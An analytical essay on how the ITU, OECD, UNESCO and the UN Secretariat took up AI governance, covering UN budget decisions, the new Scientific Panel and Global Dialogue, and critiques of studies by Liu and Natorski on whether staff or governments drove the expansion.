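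More than 30 civil society organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists, objected during the week of the launch. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they pointed out that the ITU had spent two decades defending the "multistakeholder" model, in which charities, academics and engineers take part in digital governance with governments and companies. They found the Commission hard to reconcile with that record. They asked for independent civil society and academic members, and for an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel. (Three weeks later, Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*, described the Commission as "multistakeholder" too, so the word has evidently become elastic.)

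The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* says the Commission will "complement" the dialogue and the panel, but does not divide the work among them. The ITU's published plans don't directly justify the Commission's membership either. The closest they come is the stated aim of forging public-private commitments to speed up useful applications of AI. Company heads can commit money and computing power that most charities can't.

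This is a fair reason to include executives, but it doesn't explain why people who might disagree with them are absent. The Commission also plans to examine how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft are among the companies that benefit most from that concentration, so the inquiry needs members who don't benefit from it.

A regular meeting between heads of state and the companies that build advanced AI could be valuable for governing it, but the planned subjects are less promising. They include trust, access to infrastructure, workforce skills and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgment. The overview also refers to "unintended consequences or negative outcomes", which could cover almost anything, but it does not mention loss of human control or the use of AI to make weapons.

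### A summit first, a mandate later

The evidence that staff took the initiative is clearer at the ITU than at the OECD or UNESCO, because the summit came so long before Resolution 214. Staff acted openly, though. Governments attended the summit and Switzerland helps to convene it, while study groups of governments and companies took up AI in networks for their own reasons. As with the summit, staff invited the Commission's participants themselves.

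Funding also came after the work had begun. AI for Good came to depend on sponsors, who now have some say in which parts of it grow. Staff then asked the Council to cover the funding gaps from savings.

Only member states can propose resolutions to a Plenipotentiary Conference, so governments were formally responsible for the text of Resolution 214, even if they had help writing it. ITU staff drafted the 2026 funding decision, and the members' changes to it were mostly about control.

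ITU staff have described the agency's remit more broadly than its members have. The title of Resolution 214 ties AI to telecommunications and ICT, whereas Bogdan-Martin calls the ITU "the UN agency for digital technologies", a description that would justify work on any AI system.

The ITU's staff are weakest in expertise. OECD staff designed a policy database and a definition that others came to rely on, whereas the ITU's technical knowledge belongs mainly to the engineers whom companies and ministries send to its study groups. The ITU's staff know whom to invite and which standards exist, which is enough to run a summit or a commission, but not to write a standard for advanced AI if the companies that build it would rather set one elsewhere.

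## How did the UN Secretariat gain an AI office, and how does it share the work with ITU and UNESCO?

The UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025 with six posts on the UN's regular budget. Secretary-General António Guterres had been working toward something like it since 2018. Over those years his staff and advisers made many proposals, and governments accepted most of them in a smaller form. ITU and UNESCO now share much of the resulting work with the new office.

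### An envoy paid for by donors

In his 2018 strategy on new technologies, Guterres announced that he intended to appoint a technology envoy. He also convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of outside experts led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, which reported in June 2019. "Digital cooperation" is the UN's term for international work on anything from internet access to AI. In 2020 he followed the report with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, in which he set out the envoy's tasks and promised an advisory body on AI. The first envoy took office in 2021. The next, Amandeep Singh Gill, had run the panel's secretariat.

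Donors paid for the envoy's office, so the General Assembly did not have to fund it. *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, an expert body that examines budget requests on behalf of governments, records that the office received about $5.3 million between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave $1.8 million, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also supports UNESCO's readiness assessments, gave $1.5 million. At the end of that period the office had eleven positions, two of them vacant. Junior experts, whose own governments usually pay their salaries, held three of the filled positions.

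This small team helped prepare the Global Digital Compact, a proposed agreement among all UN members on digital technology that Guterres had called for in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. The envoy's office ran the public consultation, which closed in April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. The office also worked on two surveys of the UN system's existing digital work. For the first, in 2021, more than 40 UN bodies submitted over 500 digital activities. The second was part of a May 2023 policy brief, in which Guterres noted overlaps in some areas and gaps in others, and called for "sustained, networked collaboration". The overlaps were real, but the office that helped find them was also the obvious candidate to coordinate the UN's response.

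### The advisory body and its seven recommendations

In October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its 39 members came from more than 2,000 nominations and served in a personal capacity. According to Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, they finished an interim report in two months and then consulted over 2,000 people.

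Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training officials, a global fund, a framework for governing AI data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six. It did not recommend an international AI agency with its own powers, at least for the time being.

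*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 UN report, made its best-known argument for a UN role by counting which countries take part in AI governance. Seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent international initiatives it examined, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. The count covered only initiatives outside the UN, so it left out UNESCO's Recommendation, which members from every region had adopted three years earlier. It is good evidence that groups led by rich countries exclude most of the world, but it doesn't show that the 118 countries had nowhere to discuss AI.

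The envoy's office supported the advisory body, so the staff who stood to gain from an AI office helped with the report that recommended one. UNESCO's staff had relied on outside experts similarly in their bioethics work. There is no sign that the envoy's staff dictated the recommendations. The body's members were prominent people with their own views, and the idea of a scientific panel on AI was already popular outside the UN.

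### What governments kept in the Global Digital Compact

Diplomats from Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact and were formally responsible for its drafts. They could draw on eleven policy briefs in which the Secretariat had set out its ideas for the wider summit. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* summarizes the first draft, from April 2024, which recommended that the General Assembly create an office in the Secretariat to coordinate work on digital and emerging technology.

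By September governments had agreed on a more cautious step, which was to ask Guterres for a proposal setting out such an office's functions, structure, location and staffing. This put off the decision until they could see what the office would cost. According to the wording reproduced in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*, it would build on the envoy's office and coordinate the UN system while "working closely with existing mechanisms".

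Negotiators weakened other parts too. The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) included a request to propose a new UN advisory service on digital human rights. In the final text, governments only acknowledged the advice that the UN human rights office was already giving within its existing and voluntary resources. In May, negotiators changed the aim from governing AI "for humanity" to enhancing its international governance, which sounds less like a task for the UN itself. One revision replaced the annual dialogue on AI with a "contact group" made up largely of governments, according to AUDRi's *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact*, but negotiators later restored the dialogue. Instead of the global fund, governments requested a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries, and Guterres issued it in 2025.

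Some of the strongest opposition to a new office came from people who had built or managed the internet. Devex's *Who will control the internet* reports that Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee joined an open letter to Guterres and Gill warning that parts of the draft could lead to more centralized governance. Fiona Alexander, an internet policy specialist, complained on a mailing list about "centralized levers in the UN New York sphere". The Internet Society, a charity that supports the open internet, worried in its *Global Digital Compact News Update* that small delegations and groups would struggle to follow another set of meetings. More meetings have since followed.

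These plans already included roles for ITU and UNESCO. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'*, a slide presentation from before the first round of negotiations, assigned AI standards and training to ITU, and needs assessments and the training of government officials to UNESCO. These tasks roughly matched what each agency was already doing.

### Sixteen posts requested, six approved

Guterres submitted his proposal in November 2024. He asked for 16 posts and $2.69 million for 2025. Six of the posts already existed in the envoy's office and would move from donors' money to the regular budget. The other ten, including a director, would be new. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* lists the office's five tasks:

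- to act as the UN's focal point on digital cooperation
- to run discussions among governments, companies and others
- to advise senior UN leaders on technology
- to strengthen coordination across the UN system
- to support the follow-up to the Compact

The budget committee asked why the UN needed another coordinator when it already had several. One group of 39 agencies has worked on the information society since 2006, another of 47 bodies on science and technology since 2015, and a third on AI since 2020. The Secretary-General's representatives answered that none of these groups had a broad enough mandate to coordinate work on the Compact or represent the UN to outsiders. They promised that the office would limit itself to "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight".

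The committee was not persuaded that this required ten new people. It first wanted a full map of the existing coordination groups, to avoid duplication, and a better justification for the large policy and research section. It supported only the six transfers and recommended cutting the money for consultants and travel by a tenth. British diplomats told the Assembly's budget committee, on which all governments sit, that they were disappointed by the recommended cuts to the wider package. But in December the Assembly followed the advice. Its *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024) created the office with six posts and $1.54 million, 57 percent of the request.

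The cuts fell hard on coordination, which governments had given as their reason for wanting an office. Staff had planned a three-person unit in Geneva to coordinate the UN system, but the Assembly funded only one of the three posts. Even so, the Secretariat now has funding from all members, which donors could not give it, for the head of the office and five colleagues. Staff can ask for more posts in later budgets, as the committee had invited them to do.

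They also secured a flexible name for the office. The Secretary-General's representatives told the committee that the UN has no single definition of "emerging technologies", and that governments had asked in consultations for a mandate that could keep up with change. If this account of the consultations is right, governments deliberately gave the office discretion, as Hawkins and colleagues use the term. Either way, its staff can take up the next technology without asking for a new mandate.

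### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

In the Compact, governments had agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but had not settled how either would work. Costa Rica and Spain led talks on those details from January 2025, and on 26 August the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as Resolution 79/325.

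The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a summary report each year and shorter thematic briefs if they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can explain what a policy would probably do but can't tell governments to adopt it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees may not join.

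Staff strongly influenced the choice of members. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Governments could nominate candidates and reject the list, but they approved it in early 2026, with the United States objecting.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It alternates between Geneva and New York and takes place alongside an existing UN event. The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair each Dialogue and write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate the summary, which makes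 it quicker to produce but easier to ignore. The chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

Governments narrowed the scope of both the Panel and the Dialogue during the talks. In the second draft they only recalled that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain, but in the final version they barred both bodies from military AI. They also agreed to reconsider the whole arrangement at a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

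| Date | Proposal | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | Guterres plans and appoints a technology envoy | Left the funding to donors |
| April 2024 | First draft of the Compact: create a digital office in the Secretariat | Asked Guterres for a detailed proposal first |
| April 2024 | Same draft: plan a digital human rights advisory service | Dropped the request for a plan |
| September 2024 | Advisory body: a global fund for AI | Asked for a report on voluntary financing |
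| September 2024 | Advisory body: a scientific panel, and a policy dialogue twice a year | Created both in 2025, with one Dialogue a year and no military AI |
| November 2024 | Guterres: 16 posts and $2.69 million for the new office | Funded six existing posts and gave $1.54 million |

Governments have consistently agreed to new UN functions more readily than to new UN staff. The most extreme case is the Panel and the Dialogue, which governments created without adding any posts.

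### Three secretariats for two new bodies

Staff still have to organize the meetings, help the Panel with its report and answer letters. An early draft of the resolution assigned this work to ITU, UNESCO and the new office by name. Negotiators removed the names in the second revision, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In the final text, they asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system. ITU, UNESCO and the new office then formed a joint secretariat anyway, with help from the Secretary-General's executive office.

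ITU and UNESCO coordinate the Dialogue. They worked with the two chairs of its first meeting, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. (The Salvadoran ambassador had also chaired the Assembly's budget committee when it considered the new office's request.) The Secretary-General invited governments, and his executive office and the digital office provided support. Before the meeting, the organizers consulted governments and others on what it should cover, partly at the AI summit in India, and opened a website for written submissions.

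The division of labour is less clear for the Panel. In a report to its Council, ITU describes playing "an active role in the selection process" and says the joint secretariat is working with the Panel's chairs on setting up working groups "and other substantive elements". Governments presumably kept UN employees off the Panel to protect its independence, but those employees help to decide how it divides up its subject. Such staff involvement is normal for a scientific panel, whose members have other jobs. It is also a good reason to settle who drafts and who reviews, as participants urged at a meeting of diplomats, officials and experts summarized in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

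ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office pay for the work mainly in staff time, each from its own budget. Donors may add voluntary contributions, for instance to cover travel for people from developing countries, and the resolution requires these contributions to be public. The staff time is harder to see because ITU's Council, UNESCO's Executive Board and, for the digital office, the General Assembly each oversee a separate part, and no group of governments routinely examines the full cost.

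The UN likely had several reasons for sharing the work instead of giving it to one body. The digital office had only six regular posts, too few to do the work alone. ITU had staff in Geneva, a venue and an established summit alongside which the Dialogue could be held, while UNESCO had its Recommendation and its contacts in ministries. Governments had also directed the Secretary-General to use the UN's inter-agency group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead. Choosing one of them would have offended the other, and the Secretary-General can't give orders to either. A strong central office in New York would also have confirmed the fears of the Compact's critics.

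The agencies behind UNAIDS helped design a new organization with its own staff, whereas ITU, UNESCO and the digital office only lend staff to the Panel and the Dialogue. Lending staff is cheaper and easier to undo in 2027, but it leaves nobody whose main job is to make the two bodies succeed. It also means that a government unhappy with either body has to deal with three secretariats instead of one.

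### The inter-agency working group

The group that links these bodies is older than the digital office. In 2020 a committee of senior UN officials created the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, led jointly by ITU and UNESCO. Its stated aim was to combine "the ethical and technological parts of the United Nations". Any interested UN body could join, and more than 40 had by 2024. ITU now puts the number at over 60.

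The group has no authority over its members. It exchanges information and has produced ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, a white paper and an online directory of projects. ITU and UNESCO provide its secretariat, which they were funding with voluntary contributions in 2024. Four years after the group began, the UN Secretariat was still quoting the group's purpose from draft terms of reference.

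Governments nevertheless began to rely on the group. ITU's members referred to it in their AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025, and UNESCO's Executive Board also recognized its work. The General Assembly named it in Resolution 79/325 as a source of support for the Panel and the Dialogue. In a later resolution on the information society, the Assembly gave it tasks of its own, including mapping the UN's work to build countries' AI skills. ITU now calls it "a stable institutional coordination mechanism". Officials had set up the group for themselves, and in about five years it acquired a mandate from governments, though there was no obvious point at which anyone decided to give it one.

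This success makes the digital office's position awkward. Its staff are supposed to strengthen coordination on digital technology across the UN system, but two specialized agencies, ITU and UNESCO, were already doing that for AI, with more people and more members. The joint secretariat is a workable compromise, and it probably also explains why governments saw little need to pay for a larger coordination unit.

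### Can agencies judge their own relevance?

The working group's most ambitious product is the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). In October 2023, two committees of senior UN officials asked for a survey of existing UN institutions and rules that could apply to AI. The working group wrote it, and the Board welcomed it in 2024. The white paper was also the UN system's contribution to the advisory body, which was then considering new institutions.

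The working group concluded that the UN's existing instruments provide "a strong foundation". These range from human rights law to technical standards and rules for particular sectors. The UN also has experience with the functions AI governance would need, such as reaching scientific consensus, setting norms, monitoring compliance and training officials. The working group considered it crucial that any new UN effort build on what already existed. It recommended presenting the existing instruments to governments as a single toolbox, expanding the UN's AI observatories and hiring more in-house experts.

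The white paper's method is open to the objection that agencies will say yes when asked whether they are relevant. Members of the working group picked the examples, and an instrument could qualify if it "could apply" to AI. Human rights law easily passes that test, as do many other instruments. Passing it doesn't show that an instrument would change what an AI developer does, or that anyone has ever used it for that purpose.

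The working group has a reasonable defence. Nobody else knows the instruments as well, and the paper describes its examples as illustrative. Some of the paper's findings also go against the agencies' interest. It warns against simply copying the inspection systems used for nuclear energy and aviation, because AI is much more decentralized. By calling for in-house expertise, it also concedes that agencies do not have enough.

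The white paper and two other surveys from the same period all reached conclusions that suited the organizations behind them, though each may be accurate in its details. In the white paper, the agencies found a strong foundation and concluded that they needed more support. The envoy's office reviewed much the same system, found overlaps and gaps, and concluded that coordination should improve. The OECD's submission to the UN mostly pointed to existing OECD work.

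The budget committee, which had no AI programme to protect, disagreed. In December 2024, months after the white paper came out, it still thought the UN needed a comprehensive map of its coordination bodies and the gaps between them. The objection therefore seems right about the white paper's recommendations but less serious for its inventory. The paper is a useful guide to which UN rules might apply to AI, but poor evidence on whether those rules are enough. Outside reviewers such as the Joint Inspection Unit would be better placed to judge that.

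### What the list of AI projects measures

Each year ITU collects descriptions of AI projects from across the UN system. The list grew from 406 projects in 2024 to 729 in 2025. UNDP, ITU and UNESCO then turned it into a searchable website, the UN AI Resource Hub, which had over 800 projects in March 2026. ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*, published shortly before the first Dialogue, gives the figure as nearly 1,000.

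These numbers measure how many projects UN bodies have reported. Some of the growth must be real, since AI became far more useful over the period and agencies adopted it like everyone else. But the working group also gained members, and each new member can bring a backlog of older projects. Better record-keeping, such as ITU's 2025 internal review, which helped improve the Hub, can also raise the total without any new projects.

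A simple count also gives a short training course the same weight as a programme in thirty countries. Most importantly, it counts projects that use AI together with work on governing it. Mapping floods with machine learning is worthwhile, but it does not help governments agree on how companies should test a dangerous model. The total is therefore a poor measure of the UN's capacity to deal with advanced AI.

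The Hub is more useful as a directory. An official who wants help with AI in schools can find which agencies have tried it and whom to contact, and an agency planning a project can check whether another has already done it. Budgets, results and the number of projects that have ended would be more useful for judging whether the UN's work on AI is growing in substance. If every agency considered which projects to close, as ITU has, and published the answers, a drop in the total number of projects might be a better sign than an increase.

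## Did secretariats or governments drive the move into AI?

Two recent works give different general answers. Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, compared job advertisements from 234 international organizations and concluded in 2026 that staff start the expansion, but only into subjects that matter to their organization's most important member state. Natorski, in the 2025 chapter on multilateralism, sees governments as decisive. Each account explains part of what happened at the OECD, UNESCO and the UN, but neither explains the ITU very well.

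### Why staff might follow the largest member

Liu combines the idea that states control secretariats with the idea that staff act independently. Senior officials want secure jobs, promotion and work that matters, all of which depend on the organization keeping the attention and money of its "major principal", the member state whose support is most important to it. That state can take a problem to a rival organization or handle it alone, so officials look for subjects that will keep it interested. They can move into these subjects without a new mandate by hiring people with different skills and giving them different tasks.

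Liu uses the theory to predict that staff will expand into a new subject when the major principal makes it a priority, stay out when the principal is indifferent, and cut back when the principal loses interest.

Liu also interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organizations. A former International Monetary Fund official recalled that the Fund's leadership looked for issues that mattered to its shareholders, to stay relevant. An officer at the International Labour Organization said a senior leader there was enthusiastic about climate change because "that is where the future lies". At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many member states wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada wasn't interested and the idea made no progress. Canada did care about gender, and the bank's work on gender grew.

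The interviews make the theory plausible, but the examples are about climate, health and gender rather than AI. None of the interviewees represented the OECD, UNESCO or the ITU. Senior officials also have some reason to remember a change of direction as their own idea.

### What a job advertisement can measure

Liu's main evidence is a collection of 630,500 job advertisements from 2007 to 2024, most of them from four recruitment sites. Treaties and resolutions show what states have authorized, while job advertisements show what work an organization plans to pay for. Managers write advertisements to attract suitable candidates, and governments rarely look at them, so managers have little reason to use them to impress governments. Human resources officers told Liu that inaccurate advertisements lead to costly mismatches.

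Liu sorted 3,106 advertisements by hand into 27 categories, including AI, telecommunications and administrative support. An advertisement could belong to several categories. Liu then used these advertisements to train RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general English, to classify the rest. On advertisements held back for testing, the model was right every time it applied the AI label, but it missed 27 percent of the AI advertisements.

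The next step was to calculate each organization's "focus" on a subject. Liu divides each job equally among its subjects, then averages across all the jobs that the organization advertised in a quarter. Suppose an organization advertised these four jobs (the example is invented):

| Invented job | Subjects | Share for telecommunications and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network engineer | Telecommunications | 1 |
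| Adviser on AI in medicine | AI, health, research | 1/3 |
| Vaccine specialist | Health | 0 |
| Trade economist | Trade | 0 |

The shares add up to 4/3. Divided by four jobs, this gives a focus of 1/3, or about 33 percent.

The measure is easy to interpret, but it records proportions, not numbers of people. If the same organization stopped recruiting vaccine specialists and economists, its focus on telecommunications and AI would double to 67 percent without any extra hires.

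### Before and after ChatGPT

Liu treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the moment when AI became urgent for governments everywhere, and compares three groups of organizations. The control group is 24 organizations, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources, whose mandates were so distant from AI that the release should hardly have affected them. Liu divides the rest, which had more reason to respond, into two groups according to whether their "lead state", the member with the largest economy, had made AI a higher priority.

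Liu measured the priority each lead state gave AI by counting references to it in the state's speech at the UN General Assembly's annual debate. The debate is held in September, so the first speeches after ChatGPT's release came ten months later. Staff who started hiring in early 2023 could not have been responding to those speeches, although governments may have made their interest known in other ways.

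The method is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much each group changed, then subtracts the change in the control group, which stands for whatever would have happened anyway. Here is an example, again with invented numbers:

| Invented group | Focus before | Focus after | Change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state raised its priority | 8% | 20% | +12 points | +9 points |
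| Lead state did not | 9% | 12% | +3 points | 0 |
| Control | 2% | 5% | +3 points | n/a |

In this example, organizations whose lead state raised its priority gained 9 points more than the general trend would explain, and the others gained nothing. Liu estimates the same quantity with the equation

Y = α + β(Treated × Post) + γ + δ + ε

where Y is an organization's focus in a given quarter. "Treated" equals 1 for an organization outside the control group, and "Post" equals 1 after the release, so β is the extra change that the tables above call "change minus control". The term γ removes lasting differences between organizations, δ removes shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, α is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The result is only as good as the assumption that the groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT.

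### The results for AI and for climate

In organizations whose lead state gave telecommunications and AI higher priority, the focus on those subjects rose by about 23.7 percentage points compared with the control group. Liu detected no rise in the other organizations. Where the focus rose, it rose more if the lead state's economy was much bigger than those of the next few members. The size of that economy relative to the whole membership made little difference.

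Liu found a similar pattern for climate change. Around the 2015 Paris Agreement negotiations, organizations whose lead state had become more interested in climate shifted their hiring toward it, by about 14 points according to the January 2026 version of the paper. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the climate focus of US-dominated development organizations fell by about 26 points in a year. Across all US-dominated organizations, it fell by 8.6 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

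Liu tested whether lead states were paying for the work they wanted by matching the job data with 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, covering 90 organizations. If donors were directing the expansion, extra money for climate should come before extra hiring. Liu found no sign that hiring rose one, two or three years after the extra money, and one version of the test showed a small negative relationship.

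This is useful evidence against the view that staff simply follow funding, but it covers only climate. Governments can also direct a secretariat without earmarked grants, for example when a minister makes a request in a private meeting or lends it an official. For AI at the four organizations, the known grants provide evidence both for and against the view that staff follow funding.

### How much of the rise is about AI?

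Liu combined AI with telecommunications because the model had identified too few AI jobs to analyse separately, which weakens the result for AI. AI peaked at less than 0.2 percent of job focus across all the organizations, and would still be below 0.3 percent after correcting for advertisements the model missed. Most of the measured rise is therefore probably in telecommunications, a category that also includes the internet and postal services.

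Liu suggests that governments may have responded to AI by doing more about telecommunications in general. Some may have, but an organization that advertised for more network specialists in 2023 could also have been replacing old computer systems or worried about cyberattacks.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Nearly a quarter of the work in newly advertised jobs would have had to shift toward one pair of subjects within about sixteen months, in a group that includes a fisheries agency and a forest institute. Some of these bodies advertise only a handful of jobs each quarter, so one or two vacancies can greatly change the mix of work they advertise.

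In a further check without a control group, Liu compared organizations only with their own earlier trend. The three estimates of the immediate rise ranged from 10.7 to 27.8 points, depending on which quarters Liu included. None was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test.

The most serious problem is that all but a few of the 48 organizations Liu's appendix lists as having a lead state that raised its priority on AI are European, so anything else that happened in Europe at the time could have produced the same result. For example, the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Another EU law, which came into force in January 2023, gave the European Banking Authority and two similar agencies a part in overseeing the technology companies that banks depend on. Liu names the Banking Authority as an example of an organization that expanded. If it hired people for this task, it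 was following legislators' instructions, not acting on its staff's initiative.

Liu repeated the analysis without the European Commission and got the same result, but that removed only one of the 48 on the list. The others include the EU's cybersecurity agency and the agency that runs its large border and police databases, both of which already did digital work.

### The decision about the United States

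Liu made three exceptions to the rule of counting speeches. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI, but Liu coded them as not having raised their priority. Liu reasoned that the United States preferred voluntary rules and scattered domestic agencies, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia mainly asked for benefits to reach developing countries.

These are reasonable descriptions of the three countries' policies, but they are weak grounds for the coding. If China wants the UN to govern AI, staff at UN agencies have more reason to hire AI specialists. The American case is even more doubtful. As Natorski recounts, the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration and launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023, and it promoted a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that members adopted in March 2024. Liu finished collecting advertisements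 that same month.

How the United States is coded matters a good deal because it is the largest economy in so many of the organizations. Coding it the other way would move many organizations with no detectable rise into the group expected to expand, which would presumably shrink the average effect. Liu reports several checks that leave out some organizations or advertisements, but none that recodes the United States.

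### Where the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU and the UN fall

Liu puts all four organizations in the group whose lead state did not raise its priority. For the OECD and the UN, that state is almost certainly the United States, since Liu's test of the 2016 election counts both as US-dominated. The ITU's would also be the United States on the basis of economic size. UNESCO's was probably China for most of the period, because the United States rejoined only in 2023. (The ITU arguably shouldn't be in the sample, which Liu meant to limit to organizations whose mandates do not centre on AI or telecommunications.)

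The theory therefore predicts that all four would stay out of AI, but by 2022 they had been working on it for years. Their early start may hide the effect, because the method tests for a jump after November 2022, and organizations already working on AI had less need for one.

This defence is only partly convincing, because AI was such a small part of hiring everywhere that even the early starters had plenty of room to grow. Their early start is also a problem for the theory, since US interest can hardly explain why ITU staff organized an AI summit in 2017 if the United States still wasn't interested in 2023.

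A better explanation is that these secretariats expanded in ways that job advertisements don't record. OECD staff relied on hundreds of unpaid experts. Many of the ITU's "AI curators" probably had other duties, and UNESCO used outside experts and consultants. Liu's data end before the UN's digital office opened, and they count all UN departments as one organization anyway.

The OECD and the ITU also have few advertisements in the data. Neither is among the 30 organizations with the most, so each has fewer than 1,114, or at most about 15 a quarter. A single job devoted to AI could change the focus of such an organization by six points or more. Liu's study is a good test of whether organizations in general adjust their hiring to powerful members, but it provides little evidence about who brought AI into these four.

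### Natorski's case for government control

Drawing on documents, interviews and direct observation of meetings, Natorski divides the making of an AI agreement into three stages. Governments put the subject on the agenda, negotiate the text, and decide how to carry it out. Outsiders take part only in what Natorski calls the shadow of the state's authority.

At the OECD, one of the main examples, South Korea chaired both the expert group that drafted the AI principles and the committee that took over the draft. A government representative at the OECD told Natorski in June 2025 that the chair had guided the discussion toward a framework the United States could accept. This is one anonymous interview, given six years after the event, and a government representative may be inclined to credit governments. But the account is consistent with other evidence that American officials sat in the expert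 group and the United States endorsed the principles.

The same evidence also supports Liu's general idea. A chair who steers a text toward what the United States will accept is anticipating the wishes of the most powerful member, which gets much of what it wants without having to write the draft. In this case, though, the chair was a government's representative, not a member of the secretariat. OECD staff probably made similar guesses, but there is no direct record of it.

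Natorski's argument about the second stage is persuasive, and the bargaining over UNESCO's Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact supports it. The argument about agendas is weaker, partly because several of its examples come from the G7 and the AI summits, which have no permanent secretariat staff for governments to compete with.

Natorski's comparison is also mainly between governments and outsiders such as companies. It shows that neither Microsoft nor a human rights charity could decide what went into an agreement, but it doesn't separate what delegates wrote from what staff wrote for them. Natorski credits UN officials with an active part but leaves the role of international bureaucracies in setting agendas and brokering agreements to future research.

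Some of Natorski's figures suggest that secretariat staff moved into AI early. In the General Assembly's annual debate, AI came up only twice in 2017 but in about 39 speeches in 2023. The ITU had held its first AI summit three months before the 2017 debate began. Few heads of government saw AI as a subject for the UN at that point, or at least few thought it worth mentioning.

### The resolution that failed in 2018

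The ITU's early work on AI is the hardest case for both accounts to explain. The programme for its first summit, the *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists as hosts the ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, an American charity that runs prize competitions for inventors. A participant's account from AI Commons traces the event to a meeting between the leaders of the two organizations in early 2016. That account is celebratory and cites no documents, so it is weak evidence for the date, but like the programme, it identifies the ITU's partner as a private foundation, not a government.

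Before the second summit in 2018, Houlin Zhao, then the ITU's Secretary-General, said the agency aimed to guide AI innovation toward the UN's development goals, according to an ITU announcement. Later that year, member states could approve or limit this work at the plenipotentiary conference in Dubai, where some of them proposed a resolution on AI.

Governments at the ITU's 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference could not agree on the ITU's role in AI, and they dropped the AI resolution in the final session. According to RIPE Labs' *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018), one side wanted the resolution to exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies" from the ITU's work, and the other side refused. Sweden argued that AI was out of scope altogether because it relies on telecommunications platforms but is not itself a telecommunications service. Governments also replaced the phrase "frontier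 technologies" in several other resolutions because some feared it would allow a broader mandate.

Staff of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, followed the talks. ICANN's *ITU PP-18* (2018) predicted that the lack of agreement was unlikely to stop the ITU from working on AI, and the summits did continue. ICANN and the internet registry behind RIPE Labs both have an interest in keeping the ITU out of internet governance, so their descriptions of its ambitions call for some caution. However, their accounts of the failed resolution agree.

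This episode shows that a divided membership can leave staff free to carry on, as principal-agent theory would predict. It doesn't show staff defying their members, because governments never told the ITU to stop and some clearly wanted it to do more. Natorski's claim that states control the agenda depends on states being able to agree on one.

Liu's theory also fits this case poorly. Europe and the Americas mostly opposed the Arab states and Africa on the conference's most disputed issues. The United States was probably also among the governments reluctant about AI, in which case ITU staff were expanding into AI without the support of their largest member economy.

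### Which explanation fits each organization?

One simple approach is to compare when each organization began working on AI with when its members first made a decision about that work.

| Organization | First substantial AI work | Members' first decision on it | Position of the United States | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Forum, November 2016 | Delegates chose the topic beforehand | Took part and accepted the text | Government control at first, staff expertise later |
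| UNESCO | Advisers' study, finished by March 2019 | November 2019 | Not a member from 2019 to 2023 | Initiative by staff and the experts they worked with |
| ITU | Summit, June 2017 | No agreement in 2018; resolution in 2022 | Probably reluctant in 2018 | Staff initiative |
| UN Secretariat | Secretary-General's strategy, 2018 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Promoted an AI resolution in 2024 | Initiative by the Secretary-General, within limits set by governments |

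Natorski's account fits the OECD best, at least until governments adopted its AI Recommendation in 2019. Staff suggested the Recommendation early on, but governments had chosen the subject, and a Korean chair guided the drafting.

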